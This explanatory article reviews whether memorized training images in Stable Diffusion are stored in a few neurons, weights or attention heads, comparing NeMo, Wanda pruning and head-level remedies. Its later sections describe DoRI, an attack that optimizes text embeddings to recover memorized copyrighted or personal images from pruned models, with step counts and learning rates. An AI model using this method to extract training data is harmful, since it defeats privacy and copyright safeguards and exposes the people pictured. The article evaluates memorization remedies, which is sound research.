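# Whether Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Local or Distributed

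## What would it mean for a memorized image to be stored locally?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces pictures from short written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images. Most of the pictures it produces are new, but occasionally it reproduces a training image almost unchanged. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, extracted over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from two such models, Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including trademarked logos and photographs of identifiable people. For example, given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion returned a photograph of her from its training set. A memorized image is a training image that the model reproduces, wholly or in part, instead of composing a new one.

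Such copies raise privacy and copyright problems. When anyone can download the model, filters around it help little because users can switch them off. That is why researchers want to remove the image from the model's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers set during training, and to know where in the weights it is stored. Two methods from 2024, NeMo and Wanda pruning, seemed to locate it, since setting a few neurons, or about 1% of the weights in certain layers, to zero stopped the copying. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) then got the same images back out of the pruned models by optimizing the input numerically instead of typing a prompt, and concluded that memorization is not local. Whether that follows depends on what "local" means, and people in this dispute have used the word for at least four different claims.

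### From noise to picture

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. The training program takes an image x₀, picks a step t at random between 1 and T, draws Gaussian noise ε, and mixes image and noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so x_t is a slightly grainy picture at small t and practically pure noise at large t. The network ε_θ receives x_t, the step number and a numerical encoding y of the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

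L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

Memorizing an image can lower this loss, even though the loss does not explicitly require copying. Anyone who knows x₀ can solve the mixing equation for ε exactly, so a network that has memorized an image and can recognize its caption gets a very low loss on that image. If the image appears hundreds of times in the training data, memorizing it reduces the total loss much more than if it appeared once.

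Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise x_T. The network estimates the noise, the sampling program removes some of it to get x_{T−1}, and these steps repeat until the picture is clean. The same prompt usually gives a different picture when the starting noise changes, but a memorized image comes out nearly the same every time, which is one of the easier ways to spot one. To save computation, Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, 16,384 numbers long, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

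Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model at the centre of the dispute, estimates noise with a U-Net of roughly 800 million parameters. A U-Net is a chain of blocks that reduces the picture to a coarse grid, processes it there, and enlarges it again, with direct links between blocks that work at the same resolution.

The caption enters the model separately, through a text encoder called CLIP. CLIP splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into the text embedding, an array with one vector of 768 numbers for each of 77 positions. Most prompts are shorter than that, and v1.4 fills the spare positions with copies of the end-of-text token. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) set parts of the embedding to zero for memorized prompts. The output kept most of its structure when they zeroed the vectors for the prompt's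 own words, but became an unrelated picture when they zeroed the filler vectors. It is therefore safer to treat the embedding, rather than the visible words, as what makes the model produce the image. Accordingly, a trigger is any prompt or embedding that makes the model reproduce a given memorized image.

The embedding acts on the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each position in the half-finished picture supplies a query vector. Each of the 77 text vectors supplies a key and a value, which the layer computes by multiplying the text vector with two weight matrices. The layer then compares queries with keys, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and gives each picture position the corresponding blend of values:

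Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of a key vector. Keys and values come from the text alone, so for a given prompt, a value layer's output is the same at every step and for every starting noise. NeMo disables neurons in these value layers. Wanda pruning removes weights from the later feed-forward layers, where text and image information have already been combined.

During generation, the sampling program also exaggerates the prompt's effect through classifier-free guidance. It estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then multiplies the difference by a factor, which was 7.5 in the tests in *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024).

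### What counts as a copy

Some copies match a training image almost pixel for pixel, which is called verbatim memorization. Others reproduce only parts of it, such as the background or one object, and differ in certain fixed places. This is called template memorization. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, gives the example of a shop's photograph of a furnished room that a model reproduces with only the carpet's colour changed. Web shops post the same photograph in dozens of variants, so the training data contain many near-duplicates that differ only in the carpet. Template memorization is not always harmless, since according to *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, the ordinary prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" can reproduce visual content that shows a real person.

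Researchers score copies automatically with SSCD, a copy-detection network. It converts each picture into a feature vector, and the SSCD score of two pictures is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for identical pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues count any score above 0.7 as reproduction, though other groups use different thresholds, such as Kim and No's 0.5. In the unmodified v1.4, verbatim memorized prompts average 0.90 against their training images and ordinary training prompts average 0.17, a gap wide enough that the exact threshold matters little for verbatim memorized images. The memorization rate, or MR, is the share of tested images for which at least one of ten generations scores above 0.7. For the verbatim prompts, it is 0.98 before any remedy is applied. The MR is a strict test of a remedy because an image reproduced once in ten attempts counts as much as one reproduced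 every time.

SSCD measures template memorization poorly because it compares whole images, so a change such as a different carpet lowers the score. Template prompts have an average SSCD score of 0.18 in the unmodified model, hardly more than ordinary prompts, and their MR is 0.07. Scoring the foreground separately doubles the MR to 0.14, which is still low for images that are supposed to be memorized. The evidence in the dispute therefore comes mostly from the verbatim cases.

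A remedy can also stop the copying by ruining the model. Researchers usually check for this with FID, which compares the feature statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower is better, and the unmodified v1.4 scores 14.44. Because FID is computed over the whole set, it may barely change even if the remedy seriously damages the model's pictures of a narrow group of subjects.

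### Five hundred prompts for a model from 2022

Both sides test on largely the same 500 captions from LAION, the collection of web images and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. Webster found these captions by taking the two million most duplicated images in LAION and measuring how much the model changes pure noise in a single step when given each image's caption. One step is often enough to produce a recognizable copy of a memorized image, while an ordinary prompt produces only a blur.

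Kowalczuk and colleagues treat 112 of the 500 prompts as verbatim and the other 388 as template cases. The scores of the 112 support their label, but the 388 seem to be simply the prompts left over. Kim and No point out that Webster labelled only 345 of the 500, and only 86 of them as exact matches to the caption's own image. Some of the prompts reproduce an image only from particular starting noise, some yield badly degraded pictures, and some appear to match a training image other than the expected one. Checking the prompts is also getting harder, because LAION consists of links that can stop working. The public dataset *Webster Memorized GT Images* has reference images for 351 of the prompts and lists the other 149 as lost.

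Kowalczuk and colleagues give two reasons for testing on a model as old as v1.4. Developers of later models removed duplicates from the training data, which reduced memorization, and v1.4 is in their words the only model with a "known comprehensive set of memorized prompts" in public. The claim about prompts was already too strong in 2024. Hong and colleagues wrote a search that swaps words in a prompt to increase the gap between the model's first noise estimate with the prompt and without it. They then used reverse image search to look for the resulting pictures on the web, and published lists for four models.

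| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies found by Webster | Template copies found by Webster | Prompts listed by Hong and colleagues | Distinct images behind those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 71 | 45 | 3,000 | 151 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 21 | 1,500 | 55 |
| DeepFloyd IF | yes | 2 | 15 | 309 | 51 |
| Realistic Vision | no | 90 | 32 | 1,352 | 148 |

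These lists contain fewer distinct images than prompts, since many prompts lead to the same image. Realistic Vision is a further-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1, so it is hardly an independent case. The two models trained on deduplicated data have few known exact copies, though DeepFloyd's count may be low partly because Webster tried only prompts he had found using Stable Diffusion 1. When Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Stable Diffusion v2.0, 32 image-caption pairs remained after filtering.

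Work from 2026 has done little to change this. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses the 500 prompts for versions 1.4 and 1.5 and another 219 for version 2.1. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tried the 500 on Stable Diffusion v3.0, which has a transformer in place of the U-Net, and only 39 passed even a lenient SSCD threshold of 0.3. This is weak evidence about v3.0, because it may have memorized different images from the older model. In May 2026, Kim and No wrote that v3 and FLUX, another recent model, had not yet been systematically examined for memorization. Version 1.4 is not the only model with a public list, but it and its close relatives are still the only ones with a good stock of verbatim cases, so any conclusions the experiments support about storage apply mainly to one U-Net from 2022.

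How much deduplication helps is also disputed. Version 2.1 makes almost no exact copies, and Kim and No think this is more because it no longer fills spare positions with the end-of-text token than because its data is cleaner. In v1.4, replacing the filler with a neutral token cut the average similarity to the original output to 0.14. This shows that the filler matters for triggering an image, but not what v2.1 would have memorized with the old filler, since the two versions differ in data, text encoder and padding.

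### Four claims under one word

Two papers on memorization use "local" in other senses. In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, Kim and Lee (2026) mean the part of the picture that the model copies. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) mean sparse regions of the training data, whose images a model is more likely to memorize. Knowing which pixels are copied or which images are memorized would not show where in the network an image is stored.

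On that last question, a person who calls memorization local may be claiming any of the following:

- The triggers for an image all lie in one region of the space of text embeddings, presumably around the embedding of its caption.
- The triggers for an image all activate the same units inside the network.
- Disabling a few weights stops reproduction from a given prompt. Call this prompt-level locality.
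- Disabling a few weights stops reproduction from every input, at little cost to other images. Call this storage locality.

The claim about embedding space concerns inputs and does not by itself imply anything about weights. Generating a memorized image could depend on the same hundred weights even if its triggers are scattered across the space, or on weights throughout the network even if the triggers are close together.

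Shared activation comes closer to what local storage would mean, because NeMo and Wanda pruning both use activations to choose what to disable. If two triggers for the same image activate different units, either method may select different weights for each trigger. But a unit can be active without being necessary to generate the image, and the units that all the triggers activate may also be necessary to generate every other image.

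Prompt-level locality and storage locality are easy to confuse because both concern whether disabling a few weights stops the image from appearing. If prompt-level locality holds for every trigger, then each trigger can be stopped by removing some small set of weights, but the set can differ between triggers. Storage locality requires a single small set whose removal stops all of them.

A toy network shows how prompt-level locality can hold while storage locality fails. Its input is a list of a thousand numbers, e₁ to e₁₀₀₀. It computes the sum s = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀e₁₀₀₀, where every weight w is 1, and passes s to a large block D. When s reaches 1, D draws the memorized image; otherwise D uses the same weights to draw something else. The memorized image's caption has the embedding (1, 0, 0, …, 0). Setting w₁ to zero makes s = 0 for this caption, which stops the copying. But the input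 (0, 1, 0, …, 0) still gives s = 1 and produces the image. Zeroing one weight blocks any single trigger of this kind, while blocking all of them at the sum requires zeroing all thousand, and deleting weights in D damages the other images.

If the part of D that draws the memorized image instead consisted of ten weights with no other use, storage locality would be true, because deleting those ten weights would remove the image for good. But someone who deleted w₁ and tested only the original caption would see the same result in both versions of the example, so that test cannot distinguish the two networks.

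The text embedding of v1.4 has 59,136 numbers and the compressed picture has only 16,384, so an embedding may be able to carry a picture into the model instead of retrieving one stored there. Such embeddings should not count against local storage, so "every input" has to exclude them, which requires a way to recognize them.

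## What evidence suggests that memorization sits in a few neurons or attention heads?

The best evidence for locality comes from experiments in which researchers disable a small part of Stable Diffusion, enter the caption of a memorized image, and check whether the copy still appears. They have disabled neurons in the value layers, single weights in the feed-forward layers, and attention heads, the parallel units that make up each cross-attention layer. In all three cases, the copy usually disappears and the model's other pictures stay about as good as before.

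### Neurons in the value layers

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the cross-attention layers because the prompt enters the U-Net only there. They first disabled whole layers, one at a time, and generated pictures for 100 memorized prompts. Among the 16 value layers, the first and the seventh (in the middle of the U-Net) affected copying most, and the nine later layers had little effect. Disabling some key layers also reduced copying, but the pictures often no longer matched the prompt. NeMo therefore searches only the first seven value layers. A neuron in these layers is a set of 768 weights that turns each text vector into one number.

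Generating full pictures for every candidate neuron would take too long, so NeMo looks only at the first denoising step. The sameness of a memorized image across starting noises already shows in the first noise estimate. For a starting noise x_T, NeMo computes

δ = ε_θ(x_T, T, y) − x_T

NeMo does this for ten starting noises and compares the results in pairs using SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images. If the highest similarity is below 0.428, NeMo treats the copying as stopped. Hintersdorf and colleagues set this threshold one standard deviation above the average similarity for 50,000 ordinary LAION prompts.

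The candidates are neurons that respond unusually strongly to the memorized prompt. For each neuron, NeMo averages the absolute activation a over the text positions and compares it with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

NeMo first disables every neuron whose z has an absolute value above 5. If the first-step similarity is still too high, it lowers the cutoff by 0.25 and repeats the test. Each new round also disables the next most active neuron in each layer, because a neuron that varies a lot on ordinary prompts could matter without having an unusual z.

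This stage disables more neurons than necessary, with a median of 26.5 for verbatim prompts. In the refinement stage, NeMo turns the candidates in one layer back on while keeping the others disabled. If the similarity stays below the threshold, NeMo drops those neurons as unnecessary. It then checks each remaining neuron in the same way. The median falls to 4 neurons, or about 3,000 weights in a network of roughly 800 million.

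Disabling these neurons lowered the median SSCD score of verbatim prompts from 0.83 to 0.09. When Hintersdorf and colleagues disabled the same number of random neurons in the same layers, the score was still 0.80. This control is probably the most important result in the paper, because it rules out the possibility that disabling any set of neurons of this size would stop the copying. Disabling a single neuron was enough for 28 verbatim prompts, about a quarter of the total, and disabling five or fewer was enough for two-thirds. These small numbers do not depend much on the threshold, since a much stricter one, 0.288, raises the median only to 10.5 neurons.

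The effect is also gradual. Scaling the chosen neurons' activations to three-quarters of their normal size barely changes the SSCD score (0.79), but halving them lowers it to 0.62, and scaling them to a quarter lowers it to 0.20.

Some neurons affect several images. Neuron 25 in the first value layer affects many memorized pictures of people, and neuron 221 in the same layer affects several podcast covers. Together they account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Neurons 507 and 517 in the third value layer have a similar effect for template prompts about iPhone cases.

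Such a neuron probably couldn't contain the pictures, because it has 768 weights and a single picture takes up 16,384 numbers even in compressed form. More plausibly, the neuron passes on a signal that makes the rest of the network draw the image. Hintersdorf and colleagues likewise write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. That is a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, where single neurons are often "responsible for memorizing particular training samples".

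Disabling these neurons seems to do little harm to ordinary pictures. When Hintersdorf and colleagues disabled up to 750 of them at once, FID on everyday captions stayed between about 16 and 17.5, much as it did with random neurons. They also ran NeMo on 500 ordinary prompts, and for 442 of them it found no neurons to disable. But neither is a close test of the pictures most at risk, such as new podcast covers generated with neuron 221 disabled.

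NeMo works less well on template memorization. The median prompt requires disabling 21 neurons, about a third require 50 or more, and for a few, disabling over a hundred does not stop the copying. SSCD scores against the training image are not very informative here, so Hintersdorf and colleagues compared the pictures generated before and after disabling the neurons, and the similarity fell to 0.05. The pictures therefore changed a great deal, but the copied part may still be there.

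Even with verbatim prompts, NeMo can fail on some images despite a median of 0.09. When Kowalczuk and colleagues reran NeMo on the original prompts, the memorization rate fell from 0.98 to 0.20, so one image in five still appeared. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.06. Hintersdorf and Struppek co-wrote the later paper, so the test was unlikely to be biased against NeMo.

### One set of weights for many images

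NeMo has to run separately for each prompt. In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single set of weights could matter for many memorized images. They studied the 16 feed-forward blocks in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each block has two linear layers, and their method prunes weights in the second.

They chose the weights with Wanda, a method that other researchers had developed for shrinking language models. Suppose the weight W_ij connects input j of the layer to output i. Its score is

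S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖H_j‖₂

where H_j lists the activations of input j over a set of memorized prompts, and ‖H_j‖₂ is the length of that list as a vector. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is strongly active. When researchers use Wanda to shrink a model, they delete the weights with the lowest scores. Chavhan and colleagues did the opposite: for each output, they took the top 1%.

They then calculated the same scores for an empty prompt and selected only weights that scored higher with the memorized prompts. They repeated this for a few denoising steps and set every weight selected at any step to zero. This removed about 1% of the weights in these layers.

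Since |W_ij| is the same on both sides, the comparison with the empty prompt only checks whether input j is more active with the memorized prompts than with no prompt. Many inputs would presumably pass this check for an ordinary prompt too. So the procedure finds weights that matter when the model follows a memorized prompt, but it does not check whether they matter more for memorized prompts than for others.

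Chavhan and colleagues drew ten random groups of ten prompts from Webster's 500 and selected weights separately for each group. They measured the overlap between two sets of weights as the number in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was high, especially in the early blocks and in the blocks that enlarge the picture again, and it was also high for groups of up to 50 prompts. Chance cannot explain this, because two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by only about 0.005.

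Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorization occupies a small common subspace of the model. To support this, they would also need to select weights using groups of ordinary prompts and show that those sets differ. They did not report this comparison, so the overlap could just mean that certain weights are important whenever the model follows a prompt.

Chavhan and colleagues' pruning results are more convincing. For each group of ten prompts, they pruned the selected weights and tested the model on the remaining 490. All ten pruned models copied less than the original, about as little as with an existing remedy that alters the prompt during generation. FID on 30,000 everyday captions stayed close to the original model's. The result also held on Stable Diffusion v2.0. In the rerun by Kowalczuk and colleagues, Wanda pruning reduced the memorization rate for the original prompts to 0.00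 on both v1.4 and v2.0, so it is more effective than NeMo on this measure.

In the test on the other 490 prompts, the effect carried over to images that played no part in choosing the weights. Similar prompts may explain some of this, since the 500 include families such as the podcast covers and iPhone cases, but ten prompts can hardly represent all the rest. If pruning stops the model from copying an image whose prompt wasn't used to choose the weights, those weights are more likely part of a general mechanism for reproducing memorized images than the place where that image is stored.

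The Wanda pruning results appear to contradict a finding from the NeMo experiments. Hintersdorf and colleagues disabled many neurons in the convolutional and fully connected layers, and the model still reproduced the training images faithfully. In one test, they disabled a random half of the neurons in each convolutional layer in the downsampling path. The images got worse, and generation sometimes collapsed, but the model kept copying. They concluded that these layers show no sign of memorization, yet Chavhan and colleagues stopped the copying by pruning 1% of the weights in fully connected layers.

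This is probably because Hintersdorf and colleagues chose these neurons at random. Random neurons also made no difference in the value layers, even though NeMo found single neurons there that did. The convolutional test suggests that the model can still draw a memorized image with a typical half of the neurons in one of these layers. This would also be true if many neurons there stored the image redundantly, so the result is weak evidence that the image is stored elsewhere.

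Chavhan and colleagues also tested whether someone could still extract images from a pruned model. They further trained v1.5 on Imagenette, a small set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, and included 100 of the images 50 times each. They used the attack from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which generates 50 pictures per prompt and looks for groups of at least three that are nearly identical. The attack flagged 9 of the 100 images before pruning, 8 of which were real copies, and none after pruning.

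This is useful because the model had learned these images recently, and the result does not depend on Webster's list. However, eight images are a small sample. Because the attack only enters prompts, it tests whether an attacker who types captions can get the images back, not whether the weights still contain them.

### A few heads in the early layers

Each cross-attention layer in v1.4 has eight heads. Every head has its own queries, keys and values, and so its own attention map, which records how much each position in the picture draws on each text vector. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, measured how much the prompt changes each head's map. They call this the semantic-control score:

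S = 1 − cos(A_prompt, A_empty)

Here A_prompt and A_empty are the head's attention maps with the prompt and with an empty prompt, written as vectors. If the prompt leaves the map unchanged, the score is 0. Classifier-free guidance already runs the model with both prompts, so computing the score takes little extra work.

For memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers had much higher scores than the others. For ordinary prompts, the scores were more even. In deeper layers, the scores looked similar for both kinds of prompt. Lian and colleagues counted a head as an outlier if its score was more than 0.15 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The usual factor is 1.5, so their count includes heads that would not normally be considered outliers.

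Their ablation is better evidence because it does not use this cutoff. In each of the first four layers, they weakened the three heads with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, or three random ones. Weakening the top three reduced copying substantially, and weakening them more reduced it further. Weakening the bottom three made almost no difference, and weakening random heads had a moderate effect. Fully disabling the top three lowered the average SSCD score over all 500 prompts from 0.51 to 0.16.

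Three of the eight heads in each of four layers makes 12 of 32 heads, which is more than "a few" and a far larger share of the network than NeMo's handful of neurons. This large share also explains why random heads have a moderate effect, since three heads picked at random from eight will on average include one of the top three.

Lian and colleagues' remedy removes only part of each selected head's output. They subtract the head's output for the empty prompt from its output for the real prompt, then remove the component of the head's output that lies along the resulting direction. This stops copying about as well as disabling the head and keeps the picture closer to the prompt. They applied it to different groups of layers, numbered 0 to 15, using three heads per layer in v1.4 and four in v2.0. The CLIP score in the table measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

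| Layers treated | SSCD, v1.4 | CLIP score, v1.4 | SSCD, v2.0 | CLIP score, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0–3 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4–7 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 8–11 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 12–15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 4–15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 0–15 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The first four layers matter most, and treating them had almost no effect on 500 ordinary prompts. But in v1.4, treating only the other twelve layers also lowers the SSCD score to 0.22, though the pictures then match their prompts much less well. Lian and colleagues also point out that a change in an early layer may have a larger effect simply because it passes through more of the network. So the early layers are the best place to interrupt the copying, but this does not show that the model stores the image there.

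The overlap with NeMo is some evidence that both methods detect something real. Each value neuron belongs to one head, and the heads Lian and colleagues selected contain 61.40% of NeMo's neurons overall and 77.14% of those in layers 0 to 3. Three heads chosen at random from eight would contain 37.5% of the neurons in a layer, so the overlap in the early layers is about twice what chance would give. NeMo selects neurons by how active they are, while the semantic-control score depends only on attention maps, so the overlap is not the result of a shared selection criterion.

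Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, also find that memorization depends on specific heads. They mainly study a different failure, in which one part of a prompt crowds out another. For example, when asked for a "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", the model draws the castle and leaves out the coaster. In their ablations, this failure was spread over many heads, which suggests that disabling heads does not make every kind of failure look local.

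*You Don't Need All That Attention* suggests that memorization is not confined to a few attention heads. Its method finds the text positions that receive unusually high attention and reduces that attention without changing any weights. Applying it to all heads in the first half and the middle of the U-Net lowered the average SSCD score of 72 verbatim prompts from 0.88 to 0.11. When the researchers applied it only to the heads that concentrated most strongly on those positions, the score fell no lower than about 0.3. They concluded that targeting a subset of heads is not enough for verbatim memorization.

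The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because an average of 0.3 is still far below the 0.7 that counts as reproduction, so a subset of heads accounts for most of the effect. The two groups also chose heads by different criteria and intervened on them differently. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a few heads cause all of the copying, and it suggests that the number of heads found depends partly on the search method.

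### Always the known prompts

All of these experiments use captions as input. Hintersdorf and colleagues used the same prompts to find the neurons and to test the effect of disabling them, changing only the starting noise. Chavhan and colleagues tested on prompts they had not used for selection, but these were also captions, taken from Webster's list or from their own training set.

Lian and colleagues tested more models: v1.4, v2.0, a version of v1.4 they had further trained on 2,500 captioned photographs, and Stable Diffusion 3, where only 32 of the 500 prompts passed a lenient threshold. For every model, they entered the memorized prompts themselves and did not try embeddings found by optimization, although Kowalczuk and colleagues had already published their results by then. Their remedy also selects heads separately for each prompt, so even complete success would not show that every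 trigger for an image works through the same fixed set of heads.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* states that its method leaves the memorized information in the weights, where someone with access to them could still retrieve it. NeMo and Wanda pruning do change the weights, but that may not remove the information, since deleting one weight in the toy network left the image intact.

The experiments show that, for most verbatim memorized images in the older Stable Diffusion models, disabling a few neurons or attention heads stops the model from reproducing the image from its known caption, with little harm to most other images. None of the experiments tested whether the model also needs those same components to reproduce the image from a different input.

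## Can a pruned model still reproduce the image?

A pruned model can still reproduce most of its verbatim memorized images if someone supplies the right text embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed this by adjusting the embedding, without changing the pruned weights, until the image came back. In the 2024 NeMo paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues had written that pruning NeMo's neurons mitigates memorization "permanently" and that developers could release the pruned model without further safeguards. The new experiment refutes that claim. All five NeMo researchers also worked on the new paper, joined only by Antoni Kowalczuk. The group has some interest in the result, because the same paper proposes a different remedy, which looks better if pruning fails.

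### The search for an adversarial embedding

The method, DoRI (Discovery of Retained Images), uses the same loss as training but changes the input instead of the weights. It needs a pruned model, the memorized image x₀ and a starting embedding y, normally that of the image's caption. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw fresh Gaussian noise ε and a random step number t between 1 and T.
2. Mix the noise into the memorized image to get x_t, exactly as in training.
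3. Give the pruned network x_t, t and the current embedding y, and compute the squared error of its noise estimate.
4. Work out how this error would change if each of the 59,136 numbers in y changed slightly, and shift them all in the direction that lowers it. The weights θ stay frozen.

Written as a formula, each round replaces y with

y − η · ∇_y ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

where η is the learning rate. Kowalczuk and colleagues set it to 0.1 and used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately. They averaged the error over eight noisy copies of the image per round and stopped after 50 rounds.

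A low error means that the network, given y as its text input, can separate the noise from this particular image. If it can do this at every noise level, it will generate the image from pure noise. Each round uses fresh noise and a random t because otherwise y might work for only one starting noise or one stage of generation. To check for this, Kowalczuk and colleagues generated the test images from starting noises that the search had not used.

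The search produces an adversarial embedding. The text encoder is not used after the search begins, so the embedding need not match any possible prompt, and a user has to feed it directly to the U-Net. The search also uses the target image in every round, so it may be constructing the image instead of retrieving it from the model, although the same 50 rounds almost never reproduce images that the model has not memorized.

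### Recovery after ordinary pruning

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search on the 112 verbatim prompts of Stable Diffusion v1.4. For NeMo, they disabled only the neurons found for the prompt being tested. For Wanda, they selected weights using all 500 memorized prompts, pruned the top 1% in the feed-forward layers, and tested that one pruned model on every image. They repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion v2.0 with 32 clearly memorized images.

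| Model | Pruning | SSCD, caption | MR, caption | SSCD, after search | MR, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4 | none | 0.90 | 0.98 | – | – |
| v1.4 | NeMo | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| v1.4 | Wanda | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| v2.0 | none | 0.77 | 1.00 | – | – |
| v2.0 | NeMo | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| v2.0 | Wanda | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The SSCD columns show the median, over all images, of the highest score among ten pictures for each image. This is probably why NeMo scores 0.33 here before the search but only 0.09 in its original paper, which did not select the highest-scoring picture.

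NeMo offers practically no protection against the search for adversarial embeddings. The search recovers nearly every image, and the copies are as close to the training images as those from the unpruned model. After NeMo, images generated from the same input with different starting noise have a typical similarity to one another of 0.46 with the caption and 1.00 with the adversarial embedding. With the embedding, the starting noise makes no difference to the image, as was the case with the original captions before pruning.

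Wanda is better at preventing reproduction. More than a quarter of the images were not reproduced within 50 rounds, and the recovered copies are less exact. Many of the scores are close to the 0.7 threshold, so the MR depends a good deal on where the threshold is set, which was not the case for the unpruned model. This is clearest on v2.0, where the median is right at the threshold and 17 of the 32 images count as reproduced.

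NeMo's default settings did not stop the copying in v2.0, so Kowalczuk and colleagues changed them to select more neurons. The search still recovered all 32 images. The sample is small, but it makes it unlikely that the result is specific to v1.4.

### One step is often enough

The number of rounds shows how well each kind of pruning hides the images. The table gives the MR for the verbatim images of v1.4, with the search starting either from the caption's embedding or from random numbers. (For Wanda after 50 rounds, the paper gives 0.72 in its main results and 0.73 in these longer ones.)

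| Rounds | NeMo, from caption | NeMo, from random | Wanda, from caption | Wanda, from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

After NeMo, a single round of optimization starting from the caption brings back almost three-quarters of the images. Adam's first step changes each of the embedding's 59,136 numbers by at most the learning rate of 0.1, so it moves the whole embedding by at most 0.1 × √59,136, or about 24. The embedding of an ordinary prompt has a length of about 250. For these images, NeMo therefore blocks the caption's own embedding, but other embeddings that trigger the image remain within a distance of about a tenth of that length.

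Searches from random starts, which contain nothing of the caption, still lead to the image, usually within 10 rounds for NeMo and 50 for Wanda. This suggests that the search does more than repair the caption's blocked signal. For NeMo, the success rates after 10, 25 and 50 rounds are the same to two decimals whether the search starts from the caption or at random. Separate random runs would not be expected to match this closely, so an independent rerun would be useful.

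A position paper from ICML 2026, *Memorization Removal as a Two-Player Game*, proposes judging remedies this way, by how much computation it takes to extract memorized content from the finished model. It argues that any remedy may fail as NeMo did if researchers test it only on fixed prompts. In its toy calculation, local patches like NeMo score close to zero, which fits the recovery after one round. The paper calls a remedy effective only if the computation required grows exponentially with the attacker's resources. No remedy for Stable Diffusion is likely to meet that standard, since a long enough search can make the model generate images it never memorized.

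### Template images come back less clearly

For the 388 template prompts, Kowalczuk and colleagues used a metric that separates each image into foreground and background and compares both with those of the training image. The table gives the share of images that score above 0.7.

| Model and input | Whole picture | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned, caption | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
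| NeMo, caption | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NeMo, after search | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Wanda, caption | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Wanda, after search | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| unpruned, ordinary images, after search | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

In the pruned models, the search finds far more copying than prompting with the captions does, and more than it finds for ordinary images. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that neither pruning method reliably removes template memorization.

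But the search produces more copying in the pruned models than the captions do in the unpruned one. The foreground rate is 0.35 with the search after NeMo, compared with 0.14 with the captions before any pruning. Pruning cannot have added memorized images, so the search must do something other than restore what the captions used to produce. This is probably because the search targets one exact training image, while a template caption leads to some variant of it, such as the same room with a different carpet.

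Other measurements in the paper support this. For template images, 50 rounds of search after pruning with NeMo raised the typical similarity to the training image from 0.23 to 0.55, but similarity to the image the unpruned model generated from the caption fell from 0.54 to 0.17. For verbatim images, similarity to the unpruned model's image rose from 0.40 to 0.97. The search therefore recovered the earlier output for verbatim images but not for template images, so the template rates are much weaker evidence about what remains in the weights.

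### Pruning more, and pruning again

NeMo and Wanda might have failed only because they pruned too little. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried several ways of pruning more.

With NeMo at the stricter similarity threshold of 0.288, the search still recovered 88% of the verbatim images, compared with 99% at the normal threshold.

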